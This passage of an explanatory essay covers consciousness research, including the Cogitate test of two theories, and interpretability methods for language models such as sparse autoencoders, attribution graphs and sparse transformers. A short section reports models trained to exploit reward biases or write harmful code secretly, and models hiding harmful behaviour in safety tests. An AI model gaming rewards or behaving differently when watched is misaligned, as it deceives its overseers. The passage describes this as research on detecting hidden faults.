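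The two verdicts rested on different grounds. Comte had no law that prevented knowledge of the stars. He assumed that chemists must have a substance in their hands in order to analyse it, and somebody found another way. A perpetual-motion machine would have to violate the conservation of energy or another law of thermodynamics, and physicists and engineers have tested these laws in countless ways that have nothing to do with such machines. (The academicians of 1775 did not yet have the general law of energy, but they knew enough mechanics to see why the designs failed.)

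The impossibility of perpetual motion also limits what machines can do rather than what people can know. Closer comparisons are Turing's proof about the halting problem and the horizon beyond which light has not had time to reach Earth. Both restrict knowledge, and both follow from something that people can state and check independently. To have similar support, McGinn's claim would need a law about which concepts people can form, and psychologists have none. Du Bois-Reymond did appeal to a law of physics, but that law does not rule out that a feeling is a brain process. McGinn's and du Bois-Reymond's claims therefore resemble Comte's more than the Academy's, although they could still be true despite their poor support.

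The historical record cannot settle the matter by counting cases. A question that someone wrongly declared closed becomes a famous mistake once it has an answer, while one that really is closed stays on the list of open questions, where it looks like all the others. Long failure is some evidence, but how much depends on what one expected. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a question is open or closed, and that an open question would have a 10 per cent chance of being answered in each decade. After five decades without an answer, the probability that it is closed is

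0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.63

With a 30 per cent chance per decade, the result would be 0.86. Optimists and mysterians disagree mainly about that chance, and history provides no estimate of it for a question this unusual.

### The Cogitate test of two theories

Neuroscientists have tried to find out which brain activity goes with conscious experience. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200.

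Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two of the most prominent theories of consciousness against each other in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely, and it gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex. The leading supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory, who call themselves the Cogitate Consortium, collected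 and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few target pictures, so that the researchers could separate the effect of seeing a picture from the effect of needing it for the task. Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 people and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

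| | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Best at the back | Also at the front | Type of picture in both places, but its orientation clearly only at the back |
| While the picture stays in view | Activity at the back continues | Bursts at the front when it appears and disappears | Some continuing activity at the back, but no burst at the front when it disappeared |
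| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Neither, on the measure agreed in advance |

The missing burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. Of 655 electrodes at the front of the brain, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. Participants could also plainly see which way a face was turned, but the recordings from the front of the brain did not reveal the direction. If that region broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, the recordings should have contained that information.

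The main failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, so the experiment may have missed it. On a different measure, which the team had not agreed on in advance, the front and back did synchronise briefly, as workspace theory predicts. The synchrony at the back was again too short to fit integrated information theory.

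Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not their core mathematical or computational ideas, so supporters can revise the anatomical claims and keep the rest. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the results reveal as much about gaps in what researchers can measure as about the theories. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that someone would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes the Cogitate work as support for that concession.

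Further rounds of testing are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record single neurons much more freely than in humans. A separate collaboration, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes one of its tests. Each eye has a small area with no light receptors, and integrated information theory predicts that the different wiring there distorts how people experience space, even without any difference in neural activity. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) tests one of the rival theories.

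These experiments can refute claims about which brain activity accompanies which experience, so at least part of the subject is open to science. A theory that passed every test could help doctors tell whether an unresponsive patient is aware. It might not answer Levine's question, since someone could accept all its predictions and still ask why that activity feels like anything. But it might supply one of the basic laws that Chalmers expects to link physical states with experiences.

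### Explaining abilities without explaining experience

Even if the mysterians are right and nobody will ever know why pain hurts, scientists might still explain how people see, remember and reason. They would fail only if experience changed what the brain does in a way that no account of the brain's mechanism could include.

A man burns his hand and pulls it away. If his pain is a process in his brain, a full account of the mechanism already includes it, even if nobody can see why that process hurts. If his pain is non-physical and has no effect on his neurons, we can leave it out of the account and still predict everything he does. The remaining possibility is that his pain is non-physical but helps to move his arm. That would be strong emergence, which no experiment has found in a brain.

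Some patients provide more direct evidence that abilities can be studied apart from experience. People with damage to the main visual area of the brain may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to a light there much more accurately than chance. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after an operation in 1953, got better over several days at tracing a star in a mirror without remembering his earlier attempts. Some researchers suspect that the patients with visual damage have faint experiences they do not report, and neither case shows that all perception or memory could occur without experience. But in both cases, researchers could measure the ability and look for its mechanism without first explaining what the person felt.

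Du Bois-Reymond would have objected to the example of memory. He thought it an error to think that knowledge of the brain could explain memory, habit or talent, because it would not reveal how mental life arises. But "memory" covers both storing and using information and the feeling of recalling something, and his argument applies only to the feeling. When he compared the brain with a calculating machine, he allowed that astronomical knowledge would show how the brain reaches the right answer to a sum.

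By du Bois-Reymond's own principle that movements come only from earlier movements, a complete account of his brain would explain how his lips and tongue moved during the lecture, and so why he said *ignorabimus*. Chalmers has since called the task of explaining why people say consciousness is hard to explain the meta-problem of consciousness. He counts it among the easy problems because it concerns behaviour. If research showed that people's bafflement about consciousness could be explained without referring to experience, that bafflement would be weaker evidence that science leaves something out.

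Some philosophers hold that thoughts are about things only because they are conscious, so a mechanism without experience could not truly reason. If they are right, it may be wrong to call what an unconscious machine does "reasoning", but this would not change any prediction about the machine's answers or the effects of changing its parts. Nanda's team explained how a network adds, and correctly predicted the effect of interventions on it, without having to decide whether the network feels anything.

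Complete access to an artificial network's weights does not settle whether it feels anything. Integrated information theory makes consciousness depend on the physical hardware, so its supporters expect very little consciousness in an ordinary computer, whatever program it runs. Workspace theory does not make consciousness depend on the hardware in this way and could in principle allow a conscious machine. Asking the machine is not a reliable test either, because a language model has learned from vast amounts of human writing about pain and joy and could describe both convincingly whether or not it had experiences. Researchers may be able to find out which parts of the network produce the sentence "I am in pain", and whether the sentence depends on some lasting internal state or only on the wording of the prompt. To tell from this whether the network is in pain, they would need a theory of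 consciousness that they had good reason to trust outside brains.

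## How much of large language models has been explained

The developers of a large language model can inspect every weight and unit, so if they cannot explain its abilities, the reason is not missing data. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) similarly argues that mathematics and code specify a network completely, whereas physicists have to ask whether their equations describe the real object, and that predictions about networks are limited mainly by how intelligible the networks are. Language models are therefore the most direct test of the claim that nobody can fully explain a system that learns.

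### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

In March 2021 Chris Olah listed the ways in which his work on trained networks is easier than a neuroscientist's. His essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), gives six advantages:

- Researchers can record how every unit responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same units later.
- They have the weights as well as the connections.
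- In many networks, large groups of units share the same weights, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study.
- They can construct the input that activates a unit most strongly.
- They can switch off any unit or edit any weight.
- Everyone can study exactly the same network.

The image networks Olah was studying share weights, applying the same small detectors all over the picture, so they have far fewer distinct units to study. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of the image network InceptionV1 do a similar job with about 1,000 distinct units, so people can study every one.

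Constructed inputs help separate what activates a unit from what merely coincides with it. A unit that is active for photographs of dogs might respond to the whole head, an ear, or something that tends to appear near dogs. To narrow this down, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it until the unit is as active as possible. If the result is a single eye, the unit probably responds mainly to eyes.

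Language models lack some of these advantages. A transformer reuses its weights at every position in a text, but GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 4.7 million distinct units outside its attention components. Companies also replace their models every few months, and a catalogue of one model's units does not describe the next model's.

The worst problem is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern of activity spread over many units. Two units can represent three concepts if the patterns are

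A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A concept's score, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by the matching number in the concept's pattern. If only A is present, A scores 1 while B and C score −0.5, and treating negative scores as zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), so A and B each score 0.5 and C scores −1. But if all three are present, the patterns cancel out and none of the concepts can be recovered. The scheme works when few concepts occur together, and most concepts are absent from most sentences. It also makes single units hard to interpret, since the first unit changes with all three concepts.

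### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its input, x, is the activity of all the units at one point in the language model. From x it calculates a much longer list, f, of quantities called features, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W and V are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and "max" replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all four, over very many texts, to make

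‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub> + …)

as small as possible. The squared difference measures how badly the features rebuild the original activity. The sum penalises active features, so most stay at zero for any given text, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparseness. (Researchers usually fix the length of each pattern in V, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without switching anything off.)

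In the example with two units, a successful autoencoder would take in two numbers and return three, one for each concept. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active, so a label is a hypothesis and may be too broad or too narrow. The difference between x and x̂ has no label.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a language model. It may show that a feature for Texas is active there, but not which earlier features activated it.

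### From features to attribution graphs

To connect features into a mechanism, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a network to imitate a language model's computations as well as its activity (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The network, which they call a cross-layer transcoder, takes the activity entering a layer of the language model and uses sparse features to predict the output of the units in that layer and later ones. It does not imitate the model's attention components.

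With this network, the team can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt:

1. Run the language model on the prompt and record everything, including how much each position draws on earlier positions through attention.
2. Replace the model's ordinary units with the transcoder's features, and hold attention at its recorded values.
3. Wherever the features give the wrong activity, add the difference as an error term.
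4. Calculate what each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. A feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.
5. Draw the contributions as arrows, and delete the features and arrows that hardly affect the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The error terms guarantee that the altered model gives exactly the original output on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. The evidence comes from interventions, in which the team suppresses a group of features in the original model and checks whether the effects agree with the graph's arrows.

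### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "36+59=" and found several routes working in parallel. On one route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes use the approximate size of the two numbers to activate features for a sum of around 92. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

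The feature for the pair of digits is necessary because one feature cannot detect a sum in a single step. Suppose a feature is active when a score for the first number plus a score for the second exceeds some threshold. The four scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the four for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which make 5, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. An intermediate step that detects particular pairs avoids this problem.

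The team then reversed the activity of each group of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, which looks like the result of adding 9 to itself in the last place and leaving the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the exact digit.

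Labelling was difficult even in this simple case. Using only example texts, the researchers first thought that the feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They discovered the error by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers cannot run such a complete check on a feature that concerns, say, a reason for refusing a request.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to other abilities of the same model. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed them there and activated a feature for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had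 no effect. A model that writes one word at a time can therefore prepare a rhyme in advance, although the team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and their published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

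Error terms are one reason for the failures. An error term has arrows leaving it but none entering, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can go no further. The team gave Haiku a request for malicious software with the spelling scrambled. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Attention causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model drew on that position, which is the interesting part. Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question may show the model copying the letter B from the correct option without showing how it selected that option.

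Ameisen and colleagues also tested the features without error terms. In a small 18-layer language model, the features gave the same next token as the original model in 50 per cent of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, because easier tokens would have raised the score. Larger transcoders reproduced the activity more accurately in both this model and Haiku, but in Haiku a transcoder with 30 million features still had an average error of 21.7 per cent.

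The features could also reach results similar to the model's by different steps. The graph's predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably accurate for the next layer, but the errors grew over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for short chains of causes than for long ones.

Adding features to a transcoder does not solve every problem. The team found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. People often want a single feature for a concept such as "about to write 'during'", but the method gives them many narrower features that they have to combine by hand.

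Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that lets anyone look for such failures by generating attribution graphs for several open-weight models.

### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling a finished one. One way is to limit its connections, because a unit with few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

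The team tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, it removed as many units as it could while keeping the circuit's performance above a set standard, and held the removed units at their average activity. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. (Finding the very smallest circuit is intractable in general, and the researchers had to delete some leftover units by hand.)

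One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one unit becomes active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

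Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the network would correctly close both. Among 20 tokens they would average 0.1, and it would close one. The team correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake. Ordinary networks of similar ability also failed on long lists. A researcher who had tested only short lists would have had no reason to expect the failure.

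These explanations are unusually complete, but they cover small parts of small networks. Interpreting each of the three circuits in detail took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked circuits that looked simple. The units in the bracket circuit also have hundreds of connections that the circuit does not use, so researchers understand what those units do in this task but not everything they do.

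Making a network sparser also made it worse at predicting code when the total number of weights was held fixed. A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as an ordinary network that performs equally well. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate the activity of one into that of the other. When they changed a feature in the sparse network and translated the change, the ordinary network became more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark.

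*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. So how a network stores what it has learned affects how hard the network is to explain, even when the training data are the same.

### Words that Claude could say but does not

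In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that finds concepts inside a model without tracing the whole computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a model's activity could lead it to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would alter the model's final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. If J is this average effect, h is the activity at some point, and W turns the final layer's activity into a score for each token, then the scores for h are roughly

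W × J × h

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that this activity tends to make the model say. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could mention in suitable circumstances, even if it is about to write something else.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through, the list contained "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither word. In another test, they asked it to think of a sport. The list contained "soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

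They then separated the model's representation of a concept into the part that this method can express and the remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Replacing that part alone with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while replacing only the remainder did so in 5 per cent. When the team suppressed expressible patterns throughout the network, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on harder reasoning.

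Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the workspace that one theory of consciousness describes in the brain, because the model can report them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They note that information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token, whereas the theory relies on loops between brain regions. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) examines the comparison. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory, and while they were writing, Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

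The method mostly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it finds never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. They reveal that "nine" was an intermediate result, and interventions can show that such results matter, but the patterns don't show how the model squared 3.

### Complete accounts and useful ones

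Gao and colleagues ultimately aim to understand a model's computations fully. They hope to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and find circuits in them that recur in more powerful networks. But they accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the search for mechanisms was misguided from the start. In their view, years of work had given little insight into how AI systems behave, because a very large model cannot be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They propose looking for patterns across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and measuring or adjusting those patterns without tracing individual circuits.

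Their argument about compression is strong against a complete account of a model but weaker against an account of one behaviour, since the circuit for closing quotation marks is short and the interventions support it. Their comparison with weather also supports mechanistic explanation more than they suggest. Modern forecasts come from programs that calculate how air, heat and water move, though meteorologists also study large patterns such as storms.

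A similar reply comes from neuroscience, where researchers have argued for decades about whether to start from parts or from abilities. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recommend doing both and letting each constrain the other. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in understanding speech, but they learned more about what those circuits do only after proposing the steps the task requires. Vilas and colleagues warn that people who start from the parts also make assumptions, such as whether to examine single units or patterns across many units.

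Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small network adds modulo 113, has moved towards partial and practical aims. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of unit activity fitted to labelled examples. In late 2025 it announced that it had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try simple methods first. Nanda doubts that interpretability alone can reliably reveal a dangerous system's intentions, even with complete access to its weights, and regards it as one safeguard among several.

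The choice between these programmes depends partly on the purpose. A probe that detects harmful requests can be useful even if nobody knows how the model processes them. But it may fail on unfamiliar requests, and its past accuracy gives little basis for predicting when. Knowing the mechanism can make such failures predictable, as it did for long lists of brackets. But the mechanism behind an important behaviour in a large model is hard to find before the model is out of date.

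Automated interpretability might reduce the delay. AI agents can already propose roles for the parts of small test networks, though they are worse at checking their proposals. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels written by a program, but generally found human labels more reliable. Gao and colleagues suspect automation has so far lacked good building blocks, and hope sparse circuits will provide them. They also think circuits for complex behaviour may be so large that people will need automation to understand them.

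### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was much more optimistic in April 2025. In an essay on interpretability, he recalled that for decades most people had thought it impossible to see inside trained networks. He expected that within five to ten years researchers would have something like a brain scan for AI that could find most of a model's faults. He said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

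That date has not passed, but the 2026 work on Claude gives some idea of the progress. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One exploited biases in the system that scored its answers, and its unspoken concepts included "reward" and "bias". The other wrote harmful code, and its unspoken concepts included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, a model's activity contained concepts such as "fake", and suppressing them could expose harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

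These methods can therefore find some problems that are not visible in a model's answers. It is much harder to show that they reliably find most problems. In the two trained models, researchers knew the fault, so they could tell whether the method had found it. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a commercial model, so researchers cannot calculate what share of them a method detects. The published results do not show that Anthropic has reached its goal.

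### The share of behaviour explained

Nobody has given a mechanistic explanation of everything that a large language model does, and no one knows what share of its behaviour the existing explanations cover. The available percentages measure different things:

| What researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
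| Harder tokens for which the features alone made the same choice | 18-layer model | 50% |
| Error when features rebuild the units' activity | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Error when features rebuild the units' activity | 18-layer model | About 11.5% |
| Activity expressible as words the model could say | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% |

A feature may help to rebuild the activity even if nobody knows what it represents, so an error of 21.7 per cent does not mean that researchers have explained 78.3 per cent of Haiku. The 25 per cent figure is closer to what most people mean by explanation, but it depends on which prompts the team tried and what it considered a satisfactory explanation. A prompt also counts as a success even if most of the computation behind the answer remains unknown.

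Calculating the percentage of a model's behaviour that has been explained would require an agreed way to count behaviours. Counting every token equally would give great weight to commas and common phrases, while weighting by importance would require a judgement about how much a rare harmful answer matters. There are also more possible prompts than anyone could test, so an explanation that holds on a sample may not hold for unusual inputs.

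Researchers must also weigh accuracy against simplicity. Ameisen and colleagues graphed how a model completes an acronym and calculated a completeness score for the graph. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted features.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
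| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The same prompt could count as 87 or 58 per cent explained, depending on how many nodes a person is willing to read. Neither number measures whether the labels on those nodes are right.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation has to contain. According to Vilas and colleagues, in many studies researchers claim to have found a mechanism when they have only located a part that affects the behaviour. In one example they cite, researchers located layers of a language model that carried a fact, but changing those layers edited the fact less effectively than expected. Researchers who count locating the layers as an explanation will report more success than those who also require a correct prediction of what a change will do. Even studies with the same definition of explanation may get different percentages, because circuits can vary with the examples used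 to find them, and a wrong circuit sometimes scores higher than the right one on common metrics.
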